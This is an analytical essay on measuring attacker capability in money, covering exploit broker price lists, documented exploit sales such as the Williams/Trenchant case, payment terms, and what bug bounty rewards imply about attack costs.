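# Exploit prices and attack costs as measures of what an attacker can do

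## Measuring an attacker by money

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what resources they have. Designers need one because no system can withstand every attacker, and defences cost money and slow people down. A dentist's booking system and a foreign ministry's email have to keep out different people, so it would make little sense to build them to the same standard.

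Many threat models classify attackers by type. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a standard format for exchanging threat information that includes twelve types of attacker, among them "criminal", "hacker" and "terrorist". Companies do this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the AI developer Anthropic listed the groups it meant to stop from stealing its models: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and some state programmes.

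Attackers of the same type can have very different means. "Nation state" covers North Korea, which allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and the United States, whose Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to them in 2020. Both figures come from RAND (2024), a report by an American research organisation on protecting AI models from theft. The label also covers states with far less money than either. Anthropic had to split the category, and its list included state programmes only where they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques".

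"Criminal" is also an imprecise label for what an attacker can do. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how three attackers used the same iPhone exploit kit during 2025. A customer of a surveillance company used it first, in highly targeted operations. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year a group working from China had put it on a large number of fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. A defender who had planned for criminals but not for spies would have wrongly ruled out an attack with this kit.

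The alternative is to leave the type out and name a sum: the system should be secure against an attacker who can spend up to X. This puts a lone hobbyist, a gang and an intelligence service on one scale. It also puts the attacker's spending in the same unit as the defender's, so that a company can ask whether another $1 million of defence adds more or less than $1 million to the attacker's bill. And the claim can turn out to be false. A company can give a team of hired testers the sum X, and if they get in, the system was not secure at that price. (If they fail, the claim has survived one test, which is weaker evidence.)

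Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He took the approach from cryptographers, who already judged a cipher by how much an adversary would have to spend using the cheapest tools and the best known methods. Such definitions rarely use money alone today. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers with budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also defines the tiers by staff, time, infrastructure and prior access. Group names such as "cybercrime syndicates" are only examples, and the resource definitions override them.

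### Flaws, exploits and the people who trade in them

Suppose a messaging app displays photos. Each photo file begins with its size, and the app sets aside that much memory before loading the picture. The programmers forgot to make the app check that the stated size is correct. If a file contains more data than its stated size, the extra data spills into neighbouring memory, where the phone keeps other things, including information about which instructions to run next. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. A photo built so that the spill makes the phone run the attacker's instructions is an exploit.

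A flaw that the app's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit that relies on such a flaw is also called a zero-day. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, an update that adds the missing check, and the exploit stops working on every phone that installs the patch. Phones without the patch remain vulnerable. One of the flaws the iPhone kit used had a patch from January 2024, and attackers were still using the flaw nearly two years later. The kit did not work against the current version of Apple's software.

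Definitions of "zero-day" differ slightly. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly count, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) include any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it. They found 90 in 2025.

An attacker often needs more than one exploit. Phones confine each app to a sandbox, which keeps it from accessing the rest of the device. The malicious photo might give an attacker the app's messages but not the camera or the banking app. To reach those, the attacker needs a second exploit to escape the sandbox, and perhaps a third to take over the core of the operating system. A series of exploits used this way is called an exploit chain. The iPhone kit contained 23 exploits, arranged in five full chains for different versions of the software.

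A price means little unless we know which of these products was sold. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) stresses how much they differ. An input that crashes a program may not help an attacker build an exploit. An exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a real target with its defences switched on. Buyers pay the most for exploit chains that work remotely and reliably, without the victim having to click on anything.

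A researcher who has found the photo flaw can report it to the app's maker, which may run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports with enough evidence to fix the flaw. The researcher can instead sell to an exploit broker, a company that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. The broker pays for a working exploit that nobody else has, and the exploit loses most of its value once the flaw is fixed.

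Many attackers never use this market because they develop exploits themselves or have a supplier that does. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spyware to paying clients, than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time in their records. They tied at least ten to Chinese espionage groups and nine to financially motivated groups. These counts include only zero-days that somebody detected and could attribute. When attackers get exploits in these ways, outsiders can't observe a sale, so any estimate of what the attackers spend must come from something other than a price list.

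### One exploit, four figures

People who quote "the price of an exploit" may mean any of four sums:

- Production cost: what it takes to find the vulnerability and build a working exploit, counting the attempts that came to nothing.
- List price: what a buyer advertises, often as a maximum.
- Transaction price: what a buyer paid in an actual sale.
- Value: what a successful attack is worth to whoever carries it out.

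This example returns to the photo exploit, with invented numbers. A small team spends $150,000 on salaries and equipment for each project, and one project in three produces a working exploit, so a working exploit costs $450,000 on average. A broker advertises "up to $2 million" for exploits of this sort. Because the team's exploit fails on older phones, the broker agrees to pay $900,000, with $500,000 at once and the rest in four quarterly payments of $100,000 that continue only while the exploit works. The app's maker patches the flaw seven months later, after two quarterly payments, so the transaction price is $700,000.

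What the exploit is worth depends on who holds it. An intelligence service that wants to read a trade negotiator's messages might put it at $20 million. For a thief, Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out a formula. Their thief uses one exploit on victim after victim until somebody notices how he gets in. If the victims are all alike and there is no shortage of them, the exploit is worth

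value = (p × L − c × F) / d

where p is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, c is the chance of conviction and F is the punishment, expressed in money. The last term, d, is the chance that any single use exposes the exploit and leads to a patch. The top line is the expected profit from one theft, and dividing by d multiplies it by the number of thefts the thief can expect to commit before the exploit is spent.

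Suppose half of the thefts succeed and each success brings in $8,000, while each theft carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a punishment the thief would pay $1 million to avoid. Each theft then earns him $3,000 on average. If d, the chance that a single use gives the exploit away, is one in a hundred, the exploit is worth $300,000 to him. That is less than it cost to build and less than half of what the broker paid, so he neither builds nor buys it, even though it would work for him. If defenders get better at spotting attacks and d doubles, the exploit's value to him halves, while the cost of building it stays the same.

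So a single exploit has figures of $450,000, $2 million, $700,000 and either $300,000 or $20 million. Someone who sees only the advertised $2 million would overstate the production cost more than fourfold and understate the exploit's value to the intelligence service by a factor of ten. These figures need not converge. Pesoli and colleagues treat price as depending on the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity and exclusivity, its legal risk and the available alternatives. In their account, production cost limits supply but does not set the price.

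Real sales seldom become public, but a criminal case in Washington revealed details of several. Peter Williams, a manager at the American defence contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. The contracts were worth up to $4 million and he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* (2026), from the news site Zero Day, gives the terms from court records. One contract, for $2 million, matched a price the broker had advertised three months earlier, so list prices can match contract prices. But the contracts generally paid part of the money once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and the rest only if it kept working. The last contract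 promised $500,000, in one payment of $300,000 and two of $100,000, and the FBI confronted Williams before the final instalment was due.

In the same case, Williams estimated that the sale of at least two of the tools had cost Trenchant about $35 million. This figure measures the owner's loss, which fits none of the four definitions. Trenchant had meant to sell the tools only to the US government and its allies, and its estimated loss was many times what the thief was paid.

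### From a price to an attacker

Inferring what an attacker can do from a market price takes three steps, and each needs an assumption beyond the price itself. An analyst estimates the cost of an attack from the price, then estimates the budget an attacker would need from that cost, and finally concludes that any group with less money cannot get in.

Schechter explained how the price of an exploit limits the estimated cost of breaking a system. If a buyer pays $50,000 for a working exploit, the system's cost to break is at most $50,000, since a criminal could have bought it from the same seller at the same price. An unclaimed reward can establish a minimum cost. If a company pays a fixed sum for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop, it can say that breaking its system costs at least that sum, because anyone able to do it for less would have collected the reward.

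The upper bound is more reliable because it rests on an actual sale, though it no longer holds once somebody patches the flaw. The lower bound rests on nobody having claimed a reward, which may have other explanations. Few capable people may have looked, or the one who succeeded may have had a better offer or wanted to use the exploit. A broker's list price is an upper bound if somebody accepted it and resembles an unclaimed reward if nobody did, but outsiders usually cannot tell which.

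Both bounds concern the price of an exploit for a piece of software, but attacking an organisation involves more. The attacker also has to deliver the exploit, avoid notice and get the data out, all of which adds to the cost. The attacker may also not need an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues list the substitutes: stolen passwords, a bribed employee, a deceptive email to the person who maintains the code, even a fake company set up for the purpose. If an administrator would hand over the password for $50,000, a system is not secure against an attacker with $2 million, even if an exploit for it costs that much. The relevant measure is the cost to compromise, which is the expected total spending needed to reach a stated goal against a stated target by the cheapest available route.

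Whether that cost deters a thief depends on how many victims he can spread it over. Schechter wrote that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but added in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. With software that thousands of organisations run, he usually can. Schechter and Smith concluded that an organisation cannot call itself safe merely because a new exploit would cost more than a thief could take from it alone, since the thief counts what he can take from all the victims. Popular software also attracts such thieves because the cost of an exploit does not rise in proportion to the number of users. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), an exploit for an application with 10,000 users costs less than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand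 times less.

States, too, spread their costs over years of operations. RAND warns against the common habit of rating an attack by statements such as "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop" an exploit for the Chrome browser. A state agency that already has a stock of exploits and the staff to maintain them pays only the extra cost of using one again. In the invented example, a service that owns the photo exploit might read a second negotiator's messages for a few thousand dollars. Anyone who describes a system as "secure up to $1 million" therefore has to specify whether the million must cover everything an attacker needs, starting from nothing, or only the single operation.

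The cost of an attack can keep attackers away either because they cannot afford it or because they would not profit from it. Schechter's $1,000 system deters thieves only for the second reason, so it does not deter anyone who isn't seeking a profit. Schechter and Smith themselves made an exception for terrorists, who gain from the damage whether or not they steal anything. A budget limit is a stricter standard because it assumes that the attacker is willing to spend the whole sum, so a system meets it only if that sum would not be enough.

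For some attackers, access substitutes for money. An insider usually has far less skill and funding than a criminal team of ten professionals with up to $1 million, but RAND places both in the same tier because the insider already has access. Williams, for example, was an insider who copied Trenchant's exploits onto a portable hard drive. Trenchant kept them on a network with no internet connection, which would have been expensive for an outside group to reach.

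## What exploit brokers pay

Exploit brokers' price lists are the most quoted evidence of what an exploit costs, mainly because they are public. The best-known broker is Zerodium. Chaouki Bekrar founded it in 2015 after running Vupen, an earlier exploit seller, according to Help Net Security's *Zerodium offers $2 million for remote iOS jailbreak*. Crowdfense, in Dubai, and Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, have since published offers too. The advertised maximum is for an exploit that does everything the broker wants and is sold on the broker's terms. Those terms account for much of the difference between the advertised price, what the seller receives and what the customer pays.

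### How a sale works

In 2015 someone leaked the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments and bought exploits to use with it. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with freelance researchers and brokers. Most of what outsiders know about the terms of exploit sales comes from that reconstruction.

A seller begins by describing which program the exploit attacks, which versions it works on and how reliably, but has to be vague about the flaw itself, because a buyer who could work it out would have no reason to pay. Tsyrklevich thought one catalogue entry was detailed enough that a reader might be able to reconstruct some of the flaws. Anything missing from the description costs extra. Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit from the broker Netragard for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000,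 and found during testing that it failed on Windows 8.1. Netragard replied that the description had never included Windows 8.1 support, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

The security researcher Charlie Miller described an even wider spread in 2007. One US agency had offered him $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 on condition that it worked on a particular version, then paid $50,000 without the condition. These figures appear in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices that is useful but contains mistakes. For example, it counts two deals as completed sales that Hacking Team apparently only considered, according to Tsyrklevich's reading of the emails.

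Next the buyer tests the exploit. Zerodium promised to do so within a week (Enterprise Times, 2019). Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold Hacking Team exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in then common for video and games. The company had three days to test the first one. Sellers take a risk because they have to hand over working code before the buyer has paid in full. Hacking Team offered to fly Toropov to Milan to watch the test, but he chose to trust the company. Buyers can be cheated too. Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from another supplier.

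If the exploit passes, the buyer pays in parts. Toropov got about half at once and about a quarter in each of the next two months, as long as Adobe, the maker of Flash, had not patched the flaw. Netragard's contract had the same split for anything above $40,000. When Adobe patched one of Toropov's flaws within a month of the sale, he gave Hacking Team another exploit for free.

Payment by instalments costs the seller less than one might expect. Let h be the chance that the maker patches the flaw in any given month. With half paid at once and two later quarters, the seller can expect this share of the agreed price:

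expected share = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − h) + 0.25 × (1 − h)²

If h is one in ten, the seller expects 93% of the price. The expected share falls to 70% only when h is nearly one in two, and an immediate patch still leaves the seller with half. So on these terms, a seller who receives a small fraction of an advertised price has probably delivered less than the advertised product, or bargained badly.

Exclusivity makes a bigger difference. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights to an exploit, which Tsyrklevich took as a sign that Toropov often sold the same exploit repeatedly. The gap was much smaller at another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, which asked $105,000 for a Firefox exploit with exclusive rights and $84,000 without. Brokers' published prices are for exclusive goods. Crowdfense's 2024 announcement, which Security Affairs quoted, offered its payouts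 for "full-chains or previously unreported, exclusive capabilities", with parts of a chain "priced proportionally". At Toropov's rates, a researcher who sold an exploit to four buyers would earn about a third more than from one exclusive sale, and each buyer would pay about a third of the exclusive price.

Buyers who share an exploit give up control over how long it stays usable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* points out that someone who shares an exploit with unknown others has a reason to use it quickly, before another user gets it discovered. Paying for exclusivity doesn't fully remove the problem, because the buyer can't check whether the developer or the broker has sold the exploit elsewhere. Sellers also have difficulty tracking resale. According to Zero Day, Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold his employer's exploits to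 a Russian broker, discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, but he continued selling.

Some brokers only introduce buyer and seller and take a commission. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites rates of 15% to 17%, and gives the example of an iPhone exploit that a US government contractor bought for $250,000 in 2012. After a 15% commission, the developer would have kept $212,500. Others, such as Zerodium, buy exploits themselves and resell them at unpublished prices, which can be much higher. In November 2015 Zerodium offered researchers up to $80,000 for a Flash exploit that also escaped the browser's sandbox. Netragard had recently asked its customers for $105,000 for one such exploit and $215,000 for exclusive rights to another. The brokers and exploits differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the markup.

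The end customer may buy a finished hacking service instead of an exploit. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, sells governments such a service for hacking phones. According to a price list that leaked in 2016, NSO charged a $500,000 installation fee plus $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. A further hundred cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. The month newspapers published the list, Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for a single iPhone exploit. A government could have ten iPhones hacked for less than Zerodium offered for that one exploit, because NSO spread the cost of its exploits over many customers.

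### Advertised prices since 2015

A "zero-click" exploit chain takes over a phone without any action by its owner. A "one-click" chain needs the victim to do something, such as open a link. Some chains also offer "persistence", which means the attacker keeps access after the phone restarts.

The table below lists the highest advertised prices for phone chains. Zerodium's 2015 prices come from the compilation *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, and its later prices come from Fortune (2016), Help Net Security and Paganini (2019). Crowdfense's prices come from Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million*, SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and Pesoli and colleagues. The rows for 2023 and 2025 warrant more caution because the compilation is their only source.

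| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android | Zero-click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) | $100,000 | Not stated |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 | Not stated |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | – | Yes |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million, with persistence | Yes |
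| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | Not stated |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $9 million by text message, phone not specified | Same offer | Yes |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Not stated |
| August 2025 | A new company | $20 million, any smartphone | Same offer | Not stated |

Crowdfense's 2024 list remains a standard reference. Pesoli and colleagues used it in May 2026 to show the order of magnitude of the market.

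Exploit prices have generally risen, but the rate depends heavily on the price list and the years chosen. Dellago, Simpson and Woods found in a 2022 study of exploit brokers that published maximum prices rose about 44% a year, or sixfold in five years, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. Crowdfense's top offer for a phone chain grew much more slowly, from $3 million in 2019 to between $5 million and $9 million in 2024, or 11% to 25% a year. Cyware reports a faster rise at Zerodium, whose average quoted price went up by 1,240% in six years, or about 54% a year.

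Averages like this can mislead because a broker can raise its average by adding expensive new categories, without paying more for anything already on its list. In September 2019, Zerodium added the $2.5 million offer for Android as a new category, according to PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts*. In the same update, Zerodium halved the price of a one-click exploit for iMessage, Apple's messaging service, to $500,000.

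A broker's announced budget gives some idea of how often it expects to pay its top price. Crowdfense said in 2024 that it had $30 million to spend. That would buy three of its $9 million chains, or four to six iPhone chains at $5 million to $7 million, and leave almost nothing for the browsers, messaging apps and other products on the same list. Its payouts started at $10,000, and most sellers to such a company presumably get far less than the top prices.

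### Sales with a known price

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* states that brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, and credits the finding to Dellago and colleagues. But the few sales that outsiders can match to an advertised price vary much more than this, so an analyst can't reliably estimate what a broker paid by halving the advertised price.

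Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit, and Zerodium offered $80,000 for that kind of exploit in its first price list, published in November 2015. This is one of the closer matches between Hacking Team's purchases and the list. The first figure is what a customer paid a broker and the second is what a broker would pay a researcher, but Zerodium's first list doesn't look inflated by comparison.

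Hacking Team's other purchases were cheaper. Toropov sold it Flash exploits for $39,000 to $45,000 each, without exclusive rights or a sandbox escape. Those prices do not represent the whole market, because many established sellers dealt only with governments and refused to sell to Hacking Team, while others offered it old or overpriced exploits. Vupen told the company that it sold iPhone exploits only to certain customers, and Netragard's owner said that exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit could cost over a million dollars. Hacking Team's emails are therefore good evidence of what a second-tier buyer paid for exploits of ordinary desktop software, but they contain very little about the phone exploit chains at the top of the price lists.

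A better-funded buyer, the FBI, paid sixty times Zerodium's top price for a passcode bypass. In 2016 it paid Azimuth Security, an Australian company, $900,000 for a way past the passcode on an iPhone that belonged to one of the attackers in the 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the Washington Post reported five years later. Until January 2019, Zerodium offered no more than $15,000 for a passcode bypass, according to SecurityWeek.

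The two products were probably not identical. The FBI needed a finished tool that would work on one particular phone without destroying the data, and Zerodium may have been asking for much less. The FBI was also an unusual buyer, because it was under public pressure to get into that phone and had few alternatives. It already had the phone and needed only a way past the passcode, whereas most of a broker's customers would have to get hold of a phone before they could use a passcode bypass, which limits its use to them.

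Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, the company Williams stole from. His sales are the best-documented recent ones. His first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000. The $2 million contract followed in December 2023 and matched a price that the buyer, Operation Zero, had advertised. In another contract, he agreed to provide at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. He could also earn more by updating an exploit to keep it working after the target software changed.

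The U.S. Attorney's Office says he received $1.3 million, about a third of what the contracts could have paid him. Under Hacking Team's terms, he would have received at least half. Operation Zero may have held back more of the price for later payments, or he may have failed to qualify for some of them. Zero Day suggests that he may have received more than $1.3 million, because the court documents mention only upfront payments "in excess of" that amount.

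*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* uses this case to argue that advertised prices are wildly exaggerated. It divides the $1.3 million by the eight components Williams sold, gets about $162,000 each, and compares that with Operation Zero's $20 million offer, a 124-fold gap. The comparison doesn't work because the $20 million was for a complete chain that takes over a phone without a click, and Williams sold only components. It also counts only what he is known to have been paid, although the contracts averaged about $500,000 per component.

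Williams was also an unusual seller. He had stolen the exploits, so he had no development costs to recover and could hardly offer them to Trenchant's own customers. He might therefore have accepted less than an honest researcher would. But he was also risking prison, so he might have wanted more. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

On 24 February 2026, the day of Williams's sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates, according to the U.S. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026). The government alleges that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions freeze any property the targets have within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The State Department's part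 of the action was the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions also covered a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. For an American researcher, selling to either company now carries a legal risk that the advertised price would have to outweigh.

### What a list price measures

Brokers often explain high prices by difficulty. When Zerodium raised its iPhone price to $1.5 million in 2016, Bekrar said that advanced exploits for the iPhone's new software were about 7.5 times harder to achieve than those for Android, and that this was why the Android price was $200,000. The first price is exactly 7.5 times the second. Nobody measures difficulty that precisely, so he seems to have calculated the figure from the prices.

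Three years later the order had reversed, with Android at $2.5 million and the iPhone at $2 million. If prices followed difficulty alone, Android would have become more than nine times harder to attack relative to the iPhone in that time. Android security did improve, and Paganini reports this as an explanation. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the body that handles computer security for EU institutions, also considered it a possible cause. Another possible cause was a larger supply of iPhone exploits. iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones* reported that Bekrar shared a news story claiming they were flooding the market. Zerodium's announcement referred to "market trends".

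The individual prices support the second explanation at least in part. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million and raised its offer for zero-click attacks on iMessage from $1 million to $1.5 million. Both kinds of attack target the same phones, so a general change in how well Apple protected them would not easily explain why one price fell while the other rose. A more plausible explanation is that Zerodium had plenty of one-click chains and few zero-click ones. An oversupply is some evidence of how difficult the chains were to build, since it means that many people had managed it, but it also depends on how many researchers were trying and how many customers the broker had.

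Demand can change a price without any change to the software. Cyware describes a bidding war for exploits of the messaging app Signal and partly attributes it to the app's popularity in Ukraine, where it had over two million daily users. The war in Ukraine gives several governments a reason to want Signal users' messages, but it doesn't make the app harder to break into. The FBI's $900,000 is a stronger example because it was paid, not just offered.

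Some offers look mainly like publicity. Until early 2023, Operation Zero advertised up to $200,000. In September 2023 it offered $20 million, and by August 2025 its offer for a phone chain was down to $2.5 million. The difficulty of attacking phones did not change that much. Also in August 2025, a newly founded company entered the market with a $20 million offer. An "up to" price costs a broker nothing until someone brings a product that meets every condition, and meanwhile journalists repeat the figure and researchers learn the broker's name. But the offers cannot be only publicity, since Operation Zero signed a $2 million contract in line with its advertisement.

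Over longer periods, difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the rise. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the industry who say prices rose because exploits are more complex and take longer to develop, now that large software makers have hardened their products. These people have something to sell, and Tsyrklevich warned that exploit developers benefit from quoting high prices. But offers rose at more than one broker, and for browsers and messaging apps as well as phones, which fits their explanation. A change in one broker's price for the same product over several years is better evidence of difficulty than any single offer, though it doesn't show whether targets became harder or customers richer.

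The lists also leave out most of the trade in exploits. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) collected the prices that users mentioned in posts on underground forums, and found that more than 80% of the references to hacking tools had prices below $1,000. Prices were higher in the Russian criminal market it used for comparison, which admits only approved members, but nothing in either place cost more than $8,000. Some of the forum prices were for subscriptions to websites, which makes the goods look cheaper than they are. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found a strong correlation between activity in a criminal market and the likelihood that attackers would use an exploit, so cheap exploits do matter to defenders. It also found that renting exploits as a service may drastically reduce what criminals spend on development.

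A price of $2,000 on a forum and one of $7 million on Crowdfense's list can both be correct, because the higher price buys secrecy, reliability and exclusive use of an exploit that works against a current phone. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that the US procurement system demands extremely high accuracy, trust and stealth, and so buys too many expensive exploits through large contractors. She says China uses decentralised contracts with shorter cycles and keeps using exploits after a patch is out, against targets that have not installed it. A broker's top price is therefore a poor guide to what China's contractors need to spend on an attack, since they can keep using an exploit after an American buyer would have stopped using it.

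## What bug bounties pay

Phone and browser makers also buy flaws in their own products, through bug bounties, and publish more about their purchases than brokers do. Apple and Google list the maximum reward for many kinds of attack and report their total payouts. Years before either company launched its programme, researchers had proposed ways to use such rewards to measure how much it costs to break a product.

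### Using a reward to measure security

In an early example, the encryption company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys its system used. Schechter thought the offer might have helped RSA's system become the industry standard, even though rival systems rested on more rigorous mathematics.

He wanted makers of ordinary software to do the same, but such software has many flaws. A maker that promises $20,000 for every flaw has to pay that much even for those a tester could find in an afternoon. He proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. A tester who has found a flaw would like to wait for a higher reward, but another tester might report it first. Competition should therefore keep the reward below what it would cost the next-cheapest tester to find the flaw.

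In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) pointed out that this is an auction in which the price climbs until a seller accepts it. In his example, a company offers $100 for a security flaw in an unreleased product and adds $1 an hour. (Ozment writes "$1/day", but his totals match an hourly increase.) After two weeks without a report, the reward has reached $436 and the company releases the product. It then promises at least $250 for any security flaw. Testers report four, then none for 32 days, and the company advertises that $1,018 is still unclaimed. It also pays $100 for a flaw in a competitor's product, which lets it claim that its own product is harder to break.

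People can manipulate such an auction. A programmer could plant flaws for a friend to report, and a company could get an accomplice to report a known flaw whenever the reward grew too large. A tester could also report a flaw and then sell it to criminals before the maker fixes it. Ozment suggested withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the patch is out. This deters a tester only if criminals would pay less than the withheld sum.

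In *Pricing Security* (2004), Camp and Wolfram proposed a different market. They compared vulnerabilities to pollution because when someone connects an insecure computer to the internet, some of the harm falls on other people, as it does when someone burns coal. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) includes this comparison and describes the proposal as trading vulnerability credits like carbon credits. Schechter objected that nobody could set a fair exchange rate between flaws. Camp and Wolfram had suggested using the processing power of the affected computer, but the information on it may matter far more. Schechter also thought voters would not accept penalties for people who didn't secure their home computers.

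The price of a vulnerability credit would probably also be the wrong measure for a threat model, which needs an estimate of what an attacker spends to find and use a flaw. The price of a carbon credit tends towards the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions, so by analogy the price of a vulnerability credit would reflect what owners spend to remove a flaw.

Schechter's approach is meant to measure the attacker's cost. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (2005), by Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues including Schechter, distinguishes that cost from risk, which also depends on the number of potential attackers.

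But Schechter's method requires the maker to keep paying for flaws and fixing them until the reports stop, and for a product like Chrome they don't stop. Google (2025) received 337 valid reports of distinct security flaws in Chrome during 2024 and paid $3.4 million in rewards. To claim that nobody could find a flaw in Chrome for less than $100,000, Google would have had to offer $100,000 per flaw, for a total of $33.7 million even if the higher reward had attracted no extra reports. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 security fixes in one update to Chrome that September.

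Reports may become rarer in other software. In a later dissertation, Ozment found evidence that people were discovering flaws in the OpenBSD operating system less and less often.

### What a reward implies about an attacker's costs

Suppose that finding a certain kind of flaw costs a researcher f on average, including failed attempts. The maker offers a reward R. Let s be the chance that a researcher who finds such a flaw gets paid, since the maker may reject the report or already know about the flaw. The search is profitable on average only if

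s × R > f

If somebody claims the reward R, their cost of finding the bug, f, was probably below s × R, where s is the chance of payment, and so below R. An unclaimed reward may mean that f is above s × R for everyone who considered looking. For example, if a $100,000 reward with a 60% chance of payment goes unclaimed, that suggests a cost above $60,000. But if another buyer would pay more than s × R, finders will sell to that buyer, so an unclaimed reward is no evidence about f.

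The upper bound assumes that the finder wanted to make a profit and estimated the cost fairly well. Some finders spend nothing, because an ordinary user can come across a flaw by chance, as Ozment noted. Others have already spent months learning the product and can spread that effort over many reports. An attacker who starts from nothing might have to spend much more than the reward to find the same flaw.

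Schechter's upper bound also applies only to rewards for a flaw together with an exploit, and many bounties pay for a flaw alone. In the September 2026 update, Google listed a $2,500 reward for a critical flaw in WebGL, which web pages use to draw 3D graphics. The previous year it had paid $250,000 each for exploit chains that escaped Chrome's sandbox, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The $250,000 is a reasonable upper bound on the cost of breaking Chrome until Google fixed those flaws, but the $2,500 is not, because a buyer of the WebGL flaw would still have had to turn it into a working attack.

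The lower bound holds only if capable people are looking. Even then, a reward can go unclaimed by chance. If each serious search has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent searches will all fail about 35% of the time.

By October 2025, Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded apps, had been in Apple's bounty program for five years, and nobody had reported a complete bypass that needed no action by the user. Apple then raised the reward to $100,000 to encourage deeper research, which suggests it was not confident that enough people had been looking. The five years without a report came before the increase, so they don't show that a bypass costs more than $100,000.

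Google's live hacking events give an idea of how many flaws turn up when more people look. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes four such events in 2025 for invited researchers, which produced over 380 reports and about $2.9 million in rewards, a sixth of what Google paid for reports that year. Some participants may have saved up flaws for them, and some of the reports may have been invalid. But Google already had permanent bounties, so presumably anyone could have reported many of these flaws for a reward before the events.

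For a bounty to motivate researchers, they must also expect to be paid. Apple rewards only the first complete report of a flaw and decides for itself how much to pay. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects researchers' complaints about this. A team called Mysk reported a macOS flaw in October 2025. Apple fixed it the following March, called the report a duplicate and paid nothing. Mysk found it hard to believe that two people had independently reported a flaw present in all earlier versions of macOS, and said it would stop using Apple's bounty program.

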